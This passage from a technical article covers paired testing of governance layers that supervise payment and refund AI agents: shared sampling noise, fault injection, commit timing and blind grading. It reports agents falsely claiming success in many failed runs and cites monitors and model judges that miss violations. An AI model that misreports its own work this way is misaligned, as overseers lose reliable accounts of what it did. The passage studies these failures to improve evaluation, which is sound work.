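| Acts at random | 21.5% | 7 | $252.59 | 7 |
| Reads the processor once and commits | 14.0% | 8 | $226.73 | 6 |

The program that ships at the first sign of payment ranks second by accuracy but last by paired loss. It is usually right because most captures in the benchmark succeed. On the twins, it loses an average of $113.07 when the money arrives and $393.99 when it doesn't, and it cannot distinguish the two cases.

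Paired loss gives both twins equal weight, but real captures may not fail half the time. The cautious program in the top row loses $199.42 when the money arrives, mostly by missing the deadline, and $8.40 when it doesn't. Shipping at the first sign loses $113.07 when the money arrives and $393.99 when it doesn't, so it would be the cheaper policy for these ambiguous cases if more than about 82% of such captures succeeded. Over all 321 tasks, the cautious program has a much lower mean loss, $31.37 against $163.61. Paired loss is good for exposing guessing, but a merchant estimating what a policy will cost has to weight the twins by how often each case occurs.

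The random draw of faults can also change whether a run succeeds. The program that alternates between reading and acting was right in 54.0% of single runs, but it got only 17.4% of tasks right under all five seeds, because its answer depended on which messages went missing. The cautious program scored 85.4% on both measures.

Sharma also ran three Gemini models on 86 episodes each. The most accurate model was exactly right in 93.0% of its episodes, the same as the cautious program on those episodes, but it lost an average of $13.99 per episode, compared with the program's $6.30. Across the three models, only 0.4% of episodes contained an irreversible action before the outcome existed, so guessing too early was not their main weakness. The sample is small, and all three models come from one vendor. Sharma also verified only that the twins look alike when the agent takes over, and did not verify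 that they stay alike if the agent waits and reads again.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Keyed draws control the chance events around the agent, but the language model adds randomness of its own. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the sampling software draws one. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this random draw because the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers on a shared server.

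The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab argues that results vary mainly because the load on the server changes. It disputes the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, arguing that a typical pass through a model usually contains no addition whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

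A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, which changes the order of the additions. This changes the results very slightly, which can be enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different text, and a few sentences later it may call a different tool. The two runs in a paired test could therefore diverge because other users' requests changed the batch size.

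Batch-invariant inference removes this cause by doing the additions for each request in the same way whatever the batch size. SGLang, a program for serving models, offers a deterministic mode based on this idea. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's page, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests on ordinary software, and identical outputs on batch-invariant software with about 34% overhead. The overhead could be quite different on another model or server.

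With this fix, the same input gives the same output, which helps in checking a test bench. If a layer approves every action and adds no text or delay that the agent can see, the two transcripts should be identical, token for token. But the tester needs control of the server, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp had for their exact repeats. The guarantee also does not cover what should happen once the layer adds a sentence to the model's input.

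Setting the temperature to 0 also changes the agent. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform worse when they have to choose deterministically. If the shop's agent normally runs at a higher temperature, a test at 0 measures the layer's effect on an agent that the shop doesn't use.

### Sharing the model's own noise

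A tester with control of the sampling software can keep the randomness and give both runs the same noise. One way to do this is the Gumbel-max trick. For every token v in its vocabulary, the software draws a number g(v) and then picks the token with the highest value of

log p(v) + g(v), where g(v) = −log(−log u(v)).

Here p(v) is the probability the model assigns to token v, and u(v) is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The formula picks each token with exactly the probability p(v), so the model behaves as it normally would. The random numbers don't depend on the prompt, so the tester can save them from the direct run and combine them with the probabilities from the governed run.

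Suppose the agent has just received a timeout and has three possible next tokens. On the governed path, the layer has added a warning about duplicate payments to the agent's instructions, which makes "check" more likely. The random numbers 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 give the noise in the table.

| Token | Noise g | Direct: p | Direct: log p + g | Governed: p | Governed: log p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
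| retry | 0.67 | 0.5 | **−0.02** | 0.4 | **−0.24** |
| check | 0.37 | 0.3 | −0.84 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| stop | −0.19 | 0.2 | −1.80 | 0.1 | −2.49 |

Both runs pick "retry", although "check" is the most probable token on the governed path. If "retry" and "check" had received equal noise, the direct run would have picked "retry" and the governed run "check". Over many draws, the two runs pick the same token about 78% of the time with shared noise, compared with 37% when each run draws its own. No method of pairing the draws could make them agree more than 80% of the time, because the two runs have different token probabilities.

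Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved that this method has a property they call counterfactual stability. Changing the prompt can switch the choice from one token to another only if the new token has become more probable relative to the old one. In the example, the probability of "retry" on the governed path falls to 80% of its value on the direct path, while the probability of "stop" falls to half. So if the direct run picked "retry", the governed run can switch to "check" but never to "stop".

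Using the same seed does not give both runs the same noise at each token, for the same reason that it fails with service calls. If the governed agent's first reply is one token longer, every later token gets the noise that the other run used one token later. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator for each position in the text and recreate the noise from it. In a test with many model calls, the stored states would need to be indexed by call number as well as position.

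Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared random draws to compare models. In their example, an evaluator unknowingly compares two copies of one model. With separate draws, the copies answer some questions differently, and the evaluator needs many answers to find out that neither is better, whereas with shared draws the copies always agree. Sharing draws changes which outputs are paired but not each model's output distribution, so the average difference in score stays the same. It can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate that difference when the models are similar, but has almost no effect when they are very different.

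Sharing random draws changes counts of wins, even if the average stays the same. In another experiment, a stronger model judged answers to 500 questions from six models. With separate draws, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it ranked joint first. With shared draws, the original ranked first alone, perhaps partly because the compressed version tied more often with the models most closely related to it. Discordant pairs in an agent test are also a count of wins, so their number depends on how the tester pairs the draws.

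### Different pairings, different counterfactuals

Suppose that in one scenario the agent succeeds in 60% of runs on the direct path and 70% on the governed path. For simplicity, assume that a single random number decides each run.

| How the tester pairs the noise | Only the governed run succeeds | Only the direct run succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs use u | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
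| Each run draws its own number | 28% | 18% | 10 points |
| One run uses u and the other 1 − u | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

In all three rows, each run is a genuine run of the agent with the right chance of success, and the layer raises the success rate by 10 points. But the share of otherwise successful runs that the layer ruins varies by row, from 0% to 18% to 30%. If a tester reports that the layer never did any harm, that result may come from the pairing rule rather than the layer.

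Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes. Under the treatment a patient received, outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Under another treatment, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One way to draw an outcome is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and see where a random point falls. If the patient had outcome 2, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other treatment, the same point gives outcome 3 if both treatments' probabilities are laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. With the Gumbel rule, the patient keeps outcome 2 about 77% of the time and otherwise has outcome 4.

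All of these rules produce the same outcome frequencies under both treatments, so no experiment on patients can distinguish them, however large. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) includes a proof that two models can agree on the probability of every outcome after every action and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case. Oberst and Sontag prefer the Gumbel rule because it excludes a strange result, in which the patient moves to outcome 3 even though the other treatment makes outcome 3 less likely. Their preference is reasonable, but data cannot confirm it.

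On a test bench, the tester writes the sampling software and knows its rule, so there is a definite answer to what the governed run would have done with the same noise. That answer is specific to the tester's rule. A shop that rents a model from a provider has no such rule to refer to when it asks whether the layer would have saved last Tuesday's refund.

The problem gets worse once the transcripts differ. Suppose the direct agent writes "I will retry" and the governed agent writes "I will now retry". The noise at the third position helped determine "retry" in the direct run, but it helps determine "now" in the governed run, where the decision to retry depends partly on new noise at the fourth position. A tester could line up the noise by position in the text, by position within each reply or by tool call. Each option preserves the agent's normal behaviour but pairs the runs differently.

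The same token can mean different things in the two runs, even when the positions line up. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Shared noise makes option 2 more likely again, so a cautious agent becomes a reckless one. Pona and colleagues suggest comparing the meaning of actions instead, such as whether they are cautious. Their method gave more consistent results than token-level methods on a text game, short biographies and online comments. However, the tester has to choose the categories of meaning, and a different choice may give a different counterfactual.

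Chatzi and colleagues show how quickly a small change can spread. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The story stayed the same for a few sentences, then diverged, and ended with Maeve wishing for her lost love and getting him back. With fresh noise, the stories diverged after only a few words. In a larger test on 2,000 questions, shared noise also kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did. But the change of name can hardly explain Maeve's happy ending in any sense that a reader would care about.

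Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, report better results with an agent that configures a simulated mobile network. They replayed the agent's token noise with a changed instruction and estimated the network's noise from the original run. The predicted data rates correlated at 0.93 with those of the true alternative, compared with 0.78 for a fresh run of the whole system. However, they obtained the "true" alternative by rerunning the network with its original seed, so the comparison favours methods that share noise. Their agent also made a single decision in a fixed format, which left its transcripts much less room to diverge than those of a refund agent that argues with a governance layer for 20 steps.

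The strength of the pairing can be adjustable. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that rewrites student essays to match a different grade while keeping them close to the original. It replays the noise behind the original essay, and a setting controls how strongly that noise influences the new version. This is useful when similarity is the goal, but in a test of a governance layer, such a setting would let the tester choose how often the two runs agree.

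### Repeats and averages

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the search for the right noise to share between runs. If a model's choices are random, he argues, the answer it gave to one prompt is no evidence of the answer it would have given to another. To find out what it might have answered, the tester runs it on the other prompt. On this view, shared noise adds a preference for similar answers, which helps with some purposes and hinders others. A tester who wants to know how much a warning can change an agent's behaviour, for example, has little reason to favour answers close to the original.

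Corvelo Benz and colleagues treat runs with shared noise as possible worlds that differ only in the model, so they attribute any difference in score to the model. The two views conflict over single pairs but agree on averages. For a test of a governance layer, it is therefore safest to rely on averages, at least from the point where the transcripts differ.

The fallback is to keep the snapshot and the keyed draws for the environment, let the model sample freely, and run each scenario several times on each path. The tester can then draw conclusions about the averages but not about a particular refund. The averages also give only a range for how many runs the layer rescues or ruins. If 60% of runs succeed without the layer and 70% succeed with it, the layer rescues between 10% and 40% of runs and ruins between 0% and 30%. The table above shows these extremes.

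A tester who controls the model server can use batch-invariant inference and shared noise to keep both runs identical until the layer first does something the agent can see. The tester then knows that the layer caused the runs to diverge, and can run 20 continuations on each path from that point with fresh noise. If 9 succeed on the direct path and 15 on the governed path, the layer's action probably improved the agent's chances, but the tester still can't tell which of the 15 would have failed without it.

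## Injecting the same faults into both runs

The same fault plan can disturb different actions on the two paths, because an extra call by the governance layer can shift faults just as it shifts random draws.

Four details define a fault: its mechanism (what goes wrong), its target (the tool or operation affected), its trigger (what starts it) and its duration. In the refund example, the mechanism is a lost reply, the target is the refund tool, the trigger is the first refund request and the duration is one call. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) divides faults in a similar way. Its software sits between an agent and its tools, and the user chooses the kind of failure, where it applies and how long it lasts.

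How long a fault lasts limits what a layer can achieve by retrying. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a timeout clears on a retry half the time, but a denied permission never does. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads about public tool servers, which gives permanent faults about 91% of the weight. They call this a stress profile because such threads over-represent persistent errors. A layer that only retries would look weak under this mix but strong if every fault lasted for one call.

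The tester also has to inject the fault between the layer and the tools. If the fault is between the agent and the layer, the layer can't detect the lost reply or respond to it. The correct placement also means the layer's own calls can fail, which is realistic because an attempt to read the account back during an outage would also time out.

### Four kinds of trigger

The table shows what happens to each kind of trigger when the governed path makes one extra call before the refund.

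| Trigger | Example | Effect of the extra call |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | The second call to the payment service times out. | The fault hits a different action. |
| Operation identity | The first attempt to refund order 1042 times out. | The fault still hits the refund. |
| World state | Refunds fail while the order is marked "under review". | The fault still hits the refund, unless the extra call changes the order's status. |
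| Clock time | The service is down from second 10 to second 20. | The refund happens later and may miss the outage. |

Call-number triggers are common, but the faults they inject depend on which calls the agent makes. Random triggers have the same weakness. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) decides at random on every tool call whether to inject a fault, so a path with more calls meets more faults on average. At 20% per call, the chance of at least one fault is 49% over three calls and 67% over five. Iannillo and colleagues inject faults that depend on the seed and the agent's previous tool calls, so an extra call can change every later fault.

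A comparison described as matched can still inject different faults into each run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same set of seeds for every method it compares, but the seed for each potential fault also depends on the method and the recovery attempt. Two methods can therefore get different faults at the same step, although the fault rate is the same.

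*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) models a run as a function of the task, the system's configuration, the seed and a schedule of faults with one entry per step. The configuration includes the governance policy, so a tester could change the policy and keep everything else fixed. But the policy can turn an action into a request for approval, and if that adds a step, every later fault in the schedule will hit a different action. The framework has no test results yet.

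Triggering a fault by operation identity is usually the best way to test how a layer handles one particular failure. Triggering by world state suits faults that depend on that state, such as a rate limit that applies after ten calls in a second. A layer that spaces out the calls would avoid that fault, and the tester should count this as part of the layer's effect.

### The refund that missed the outage

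Faults triggered by clock time are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the payment service is down from second 10 to second 20. On the direct path, the agent requests the refund at second 12, gets an error and gives up. On the governed path, the layer holds the request until a supervisor approves it, so it reaches the service at second 25 and succeeds. D is 1, but whether that success counts as an effect of the delay depends on the estimand.

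For this customer and this outage, it did. The wait is part of the layer, so the total effect includes it.

An engineer may instead want to know whether the layer can handle a failed refund. The fault should then depend on the operation, so that the first refund attempt fails on both paths. If neither the agent nor the layer tries again, both runs fail and D is 0. D is a controlled direct effect here because the tester holds the failure of the first attempt fixed.

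A shop deciding whether to install the layer needs the average of D over outages at different times. Suppose an outage lasts 10 seconds and starts at a random moment between second 0 and second 100. The direct request at second 12 fails if the outage starts between seconds 2 and 12. The governed request at second 25 fails if it starts between seconds 15 and 25. Each request has a 10% chance of failing, so D is 1 in 10% of pairs and −1 in another 10%. The average is 0 because the wait for approval is as likely to move a request into an outage as out of one.

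Suppose another layer waits only after a failure. It sends the request at second 12 and, if that fails, sends it again 13 seconds later. Any outage that caused the failure has ended by then, so this layer rescues 10% of the refunds and ruins none. The average is therefore 0.10, although the wait is just as long.

If a tester always placed the outage between seconds 10 and 20 because direct agents tend to send their requests then, almost any slow layer would seem to help. It is better to draw the outage's starting times without regard to when either path makes its calls. Testing a pass-through wrapper with the same delay as the supervisor is also useful. In the original pair, the wrapper would also succeed at second 25, which shows that the supervisor's judgement added nothing.

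Real clocks also add noise. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected a delay of about 15 seconds into messages between agents. The measured change in duration ranged from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agents' working time also varied. An agent may therefore hit a ten-second outage in one run and miss it in the next. A simulated clock avoids this if it advances by a fixed amount for each call and also counts the layer's delay.

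### Before, during and after the commit

A service commits a change when it makes the change permanent. The agent sees the same timeout whether a fault occurs before, during or after the commit, but the effect of a retry depends on when the fault occurred. The table assumes that the agent retries immediately and that the service doesn't recognise repeated requests.

| When the fault strikes | State when the agent retries | Result of the retry |
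|---|---|---|
| Before the commit, and the request never arrives | No refund | One refund |
| During an all-or-nothing transaction | No refund, because the service undoes the unfinished work | One refund |
| After the commit | One refund | Two refunds |

A retry creates a duplicate only if the first request also commits. If a batch of separate refunds stops halfway, the finished refunds have already committed, and repeating the whole batch pays them twice. A slow request can also commit after the agent has stopped waiting. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), resending the request with the same idempotency key is safe in all these cases if the service executes each key at most once and resumes interrupted batches where they stopped.

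*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that handles failures both before and after the commit. The service records the request's identifier in the same transaction as the change. If the transaction fails, neither is saved, so a retry can execute. If the reply is lost after the commit, the service finds the record on retry and returns the original receipt.

The timing of the fault can reverse the sign of D. For example, a layer might block every repeated refund request without checking the account. If the fault occurs after the commit, the layer prevents a double payment and D is 1. If it occurs before the commit, the layer blocks the retry that would have paid the customer, and D is −1. A test that injects only one of these faults would make the layer look either excellent or harmful.

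*UndoBench* shows that the service matters too. When the benchmark dropped the acknowledgement after the service had made the change, blind retrying duplicated the action in 60% of trials on one payment workflow and 35% on another. Idempotency keys improved results on each workflow by the same number of percentage points. Across the whole benchmark, the configuration with keys gained only 10.7 points because some services didn't support them, and this gain was not statistically established.

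### Fault and path together

A layer can score well under a fault without protecting against it, for example because it helps just as much when nothing goes wrong. To separate the two, the tester runs every scenario in four conditions: each path with and without the fault. The layer's protection is its effect under the fault minus its effect on clean runs:

Protection = [S(governed, fault) − S(direct, fault)] − [S(governed, clean) − S(direct, clean)],

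where S is the success rate. This is the interaction formula from the two-by-two test of components, with the fault as one component and the layer as the other. An invented example has these success rates:

| | Direct | Governed | Effect of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Fault | 50% | 70% | +20 points |

The protection is 20 − (−6) = 26 points. This is also the difference between the 40 points the direct agent loses to the fault and the 14 points the governed agent loses. The shop should expect an average gain of less than 26 points. If the fault occurs in a fraction q of its tasks, the average gain is 20q − 6(1 − q), which is positive only if q is more than 23%.

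Clean runs are necessary because agents also fail without faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) counted an agent as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run of the same model and task. After a tool disappeared, agents recovered in 39.9% of trials, about 60 points short of full recovery. But two clean runs ended in the same state just 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool accounts for only roughly 23 of those points.

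The same correction can sharply reduce an apparent ability to detect faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a language model that reviews agents' transcripts. When shown only outcomes, the model flagged 84% of the faults that changed the final result, but it also flagged many clean runs. Subtracting the rate for clean runs left 39 percentage points.

The clean runs should have the fault-injection software installed but idle, in case its presence alone affects the agent. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without their software, with it idle, and with it injecting faults. They found no significant difference between the first two conditions in 18 tests. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

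### Three of the four cells

*AgentCheck* runs each scenario up to three times. The clean run records every tool response, along with the tool, its inputs and the call number. The faulted run reuses those responses but changes one. The mitigated run repeats the same fault with a protective measure around the agent, such as software that retries failed calls. Any call that isn't in the record goes to the live tool.

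The workbench has ten scenarios for each of 12 faults. For five of these faults, the table shows how many of the ten scenarios the workbench's weakest agent passed. That agent is based on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Fault | No mitigation | Retry | All mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Service error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
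| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retrying solved every timeout scenario but didn't help with outdated data, because the software had no indication that the data were wrong. Combining the mitigations worked less well on timeouts than retrying alone, so they may interfere with one another.

Agents succeed on denied permissions largely because *AgentCheck* changes only a single response, so a retry reaches a working tool. In practice, a denied permission usually persists, and a retry would fail too.

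The unmitigated results also vary. In *AgentCheck*'s comparison of five agents, the same Llama agent passed eight of the ten service-error scenarios without mitigation, compared with five in the other experiment. Retrying therefore gained either two scenarios or five, depending on which baseline is right. Repeating 36 scenarios with the same stored responses gave identical results, but that check evidently didn't test whatever differed between the two experiments.

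*AgentCheck* has no mitigated run without a fault, so it covers only three of the four combinations of fault and mitigation. It can confirm that a mitigation fixes a particular failure, but it can't show whether the mitigation harms tasks that would otherwise have gone well.

### Checking the request or the result

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, compared layers that check different things. A rule check examines the command an agent submits, for example to see whether it writes to a permitted table. Their own system, EffectMatch, executes the command provisionally, compares all the resulting changes with an approved list, and saves them only if they match.

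On three database tasks, each repeated three times, the researchers left the command unchanged but made the database add a record, omit one or store a wrong value. The command was permitted, so the rule check let it through. When the command itself contained an unapproved write, the rule check blocked all nine attempts.

On business tasks such as shopping and travel booking, the researchers compared EffectMatch with a simpler safeguard that discards all changes if any tool reports an error. The table shows how often each path saved a wrong result. The simpler check is the rule check in the first three rows and the discard-on-error safeguard in the others.

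| Tasks | Fault | Direct | Simpler check | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | Added record | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 database tasks | Omitted record | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 database tasks | Altered value | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 12 business tasks | Omitted write | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 business tasks | Duplicated write | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
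| 12 business tasks | Altered value | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 business tasks | Extra change to a field | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 206 business tasks | Omitted write | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| 206 business tasks | Duplicated write | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

Without injected faults, the direct path and EffectMatch saved the right result every time. The discard-on-error safeguard did so in 597 of 618 runs of the large set. It discarded correct results in the other 21 because of an earlier tool error, even though the run had recovered.

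Many of the faults did no damage. Duplicating a write left the right result in 480 of the 618 runs, for example when the second write stored the same value again. The researchers kept these runs in the totals, which is right for estimating the effect of the whole fault plan. Harmless faults also show how often a safeguard blocks unnecessarily. In the smaller set of business tasks, 27 of the 36 duplications were harmless, and the discard-on-error safeguard still blocked 12 of them.

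EffectMatch's perfect score on the 206 tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the checker and the scorer used the saved result of a clean run as the correct answer. A complete comparison was therefore bound to reject every wrong result. For the database tasks and the 12 business tasks, the researchers worked out the approved changes from the request and the business rules before execution. A real shop would also have to list the approved changes for each action.

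All of these faulted runs replayed fixed calls, so they measure a fixed-list effect. Blocking a wrong change also doesn't complete the task. The researchers tested live agents only without faults, on six tasks. The agents produced correct results in all 108 runs, but EffectMatch at first saved only 51 of the 54 results from its runs. After the researchers corrected how EffectMatch finished a run, the three failed runs succeeded on a second attempt. The two faulted cells of the two-by-two therefore have no data for live agents.

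Another experiment shows why the clean cells matter. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of requests. One request in each pair would cause a hidden extra change, but the information available before execution was identical for both. The model withheld approval from 30 of the 38 harmful requests and also from 30 of the 38 harmless ones, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

### Testing only tasks the agent can do

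An agent that fails under a fault might have failed anyway, so *SSCBench* injects faults only where the same model configuration has already solved the task without one. The benchmark includes 1,191 faulted runs across five configurations, and the fault took effect in all but two of those runs. Three of its four faults corrupt a value that a tool returns. The fourth blocks a change to a flight booking while the tool reports success.

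This rule can give different models different tasks, because a model that can solve only easy tasks faces the fault only on easy tasks. Each fault had 30 scenarios. For the fault that alters an option on an ordered product, each configuration qualified on only 18 to 22 scenarios. For each of the other three faults, every configuration qualified on at least 26. The main differences between models remained when the researchers repeated their analysis on scenarios that all configurations had solved.

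An agent can also succeed in a clean run by luck. Suppose it solves each of 100 tasks half the time. About 50 tasks will qualify by being solved in the clean run, but the agent will solve only about 25 of those in the next run, even if the fault is harmless. Comparing the faulted runs with the qualifying runs would make it look as if the fault had halved the success rate. The tester therefore needs a fresh clean run of the qualifying tasks as the baseline.

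The results of testing a governance layer also depend on which path must succeed without faults for a scenario to be kept. Suppose the layer blocks a legitimate refund in 10 of 100 scenarios even when no fault is injected. Keeping only the scenarios that the governed path solves without faults would remove those 10 and hide the harm the layer causes. Requiring the direct path to succeed instead would remove scenarios in which the layer helps even without a fault.

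The two-by-two makes such a rule unnecessary because its clean runs already show how often each path fails without the fault. If four runs per scenario are too many, the tester can use separate runs on the direct path to select scenarios, then keep every selected scenario in all four conditions. The result then applies to tasks the agent can do without the layer.

### Faults that never occur

Some runs never reach the planned fault because the agent chooses another tool or gives up early, or because the layer blocks its call. Dropping these runs could bias the comparison, since the change in execution path may be why they missed the fault.

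Suppose the plan is to lose the reply to the first refund request in each of 100 scenarios. On the direct path, every request reaches the service. On the governed path, the layer wrongly blocks 30 requests before they reach the service, and those customers receive no refund.

| Pairs | Number | Direct successes | Governed successes | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault occurs on both paths | 70 | 42 | 65 | +0.33 |
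| Layer blocks the request first | 30 | 18 | 0 | −0.60 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 65 | +0.05 |

Dropping the 30 pairs would raise the layer's apparent benefit from 5 points to 33, because it removes the cases that the layer spoiled. Dropping pairs can also hide a real benefit if a layer avoided the fault in those pairs by stopping an unnecessary call.

Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 trials because the fault never occurred. Most of these trials involved faults tied to a specific tool. The fault didn't occur in 29% of trials assigned a missing tool and 26% of those assigned a renamed input. Such trials stayed in the analysis only if the agent called the affected tool, so a comparison between models may involve different mixes of tasks.

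Iannillo and colleagues included runs that never met a fault in their main result. There were 55 of these among their 450 runs with fault injection, including 17 in which the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. The average task score fell by 60% over all runs and by 67% without those 55. The 60% drop is the effect of the whole fault plan on these agents. The 67% drop covers only runs that met a fault, and the agents' own choices partly determined which runs those were.

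Grouping runs by what the agent saw after the fault causes the same problem. In the flight-booking test, *SSCBench* found that agents accepted the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had already seen the unchanged booking in 17 of those runs, saw it later in 27 and never saw it in 57. *SSCBench* doesn't treat differences between such groups as causal, because the agent decides whether to look. It also ran a paired test that removed a cue to read the booking again. Without the cue, agents reread the booking in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and accepted the false report in all 115, up from 76. This is better evidence of the cue's effect, because the researchers chose which runs had it.

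A tester should therefore keep every pair when estimating the total effect, and separately report how many runs in each arm met the fault. In the refund example, 100 runs met it on the direct path and 70 on the governed path, so a reader would know to ask what happened in the other 30 governed runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared every faulted run with a clean run of the same input to check that the fault had left its expected trace. When it hadn't, they fixed the injection software instead of discarding the case. After such a fix in a paired test, the tester should rerun both arms, even if the defect affected only one.

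To study only cases in which the fault occurs, the tester has to select them by something the layer can't change. If the two runs share all their randomness, the tester can keep every scenario in which the fault occurs in the direct run, whatever happens on the governed path. If the model samples freely, the tester should use a separate direct run to select scenarios, because otherwise chance events in the scored run also influence which pairs remain. The tester can also branch both runs just before the faulty call, but this misses anything the layer prevented or spoiled earlier in the task.

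## Scoring what each run did to the world

In the refund example, the agent gives the same final report on both paths, so the tester has to score the account itself, using the same procedure for both runs. The agent's report and the governance layer's log are easier to collect, but their errors can differ between the arms, and that difference would become part of D.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show it didn't. Agents made such claims in 36% of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, with a range of 13% to 79% across models. A layer could change this share without changing the outcomes. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail on each path, and the agent wrongly claims success in 10 of the direct failures but only 2 of the governed ones. Counting the agent's claims gives 90 successes on the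 direct path and 82 on the governed path, so a layer that made the agent more honest would appear to lower the success rate by 8 percentage points.

Having another model read the transcript doesn't reliably detect false successes. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. The best judge scored a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished.

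A layer's log has a different gap, because it contains only what the layer detected. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), the monitors of a governance layer for robots missed 38.7% of violations. A tester who counted harm from that log would miss those violations too. The direct path has no such log, so the tester would also have nothing to compare the layer's log with.

### Grading without knowing the arm

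*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do construction companies' accounts, grades how each run changes the applications' state. It resets the applications, saves their state before and after the run, and compares the changes with a list of expected changes and a list of forbidden ones. If the environment is deterministic, a tester can also regrade a run under a corrected rule without running the agent again. *AgentMercury* (2026) does this by rebuilding the final state from the starting state and the recorded actions.

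To keep the grading blind, the tester exports both final states in the same format, removes the layer's own tables and approval codes, and grades the runs in random order. This matters even if the grader is a program. If the layer adds "approved under rule 7" to the note on every refund, a program that expects an exact note will mark every governed run as failed.

A model grader needs similar limits. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of consumer tasks, gives its grader the state changes and the agent's reply, and tells it to credit only actions that the agent completed. *DUET* (2026) forbids its grader from using task names, fault labels or benchmark metadata as proof. A tester could add the name of the arm to that list.

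Some outcomes can't be graded completely blind, because a refusal message in the transcript reveals which arm produced it, and only the governed path can wrongly block an action. The tester should therefore grade the final states before opening the messages and the layer's log. The list of legitimate actions should be complete before the first run, so that what the layer blocks can't influence it.

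### Six outcomes and one score

| Outcome | What the tester checks | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Every requested change is there, with the right value | The customer has received 80 dollars |
| Harmful effect | Changes that nobody requested or that the rules forbid | Another customer receives the money |
| Duplicate effect | How often each change took effect | The service pays one refund twice |
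| Legitimate action wrongly blocked | Blocked actions against the list of legitimate ones | The layer blocks the first refund |
| False claim of success | The agent's final message against the graded state | The agent reports a refund that never arrived |
| Cost and delay | Tokens, fees, staff time and time until the effect | A supervisor spends two minutes on approval |

A duplicate is often harmful too, but the tester should count duplicates separately because many layers exist to prevent them. The tester should count effects rather than calls, since some repeated calls are harmless. Yuvin Labs also counts different failures separately in ConsequenceBench.

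In an invented test of 100 refund scenarios, a strict layer prevents most double payments but also blocks legitimate refunds.

| Result per 100 scenarios | Direct | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one refund | 80 | 74 |
| Double payment | 15 | 2 |
| No refund | 5 | 24 |
| Legitimate refund blocked | 0 | 20 |
| False claim of success | 17 | 6 |
| Average time | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |

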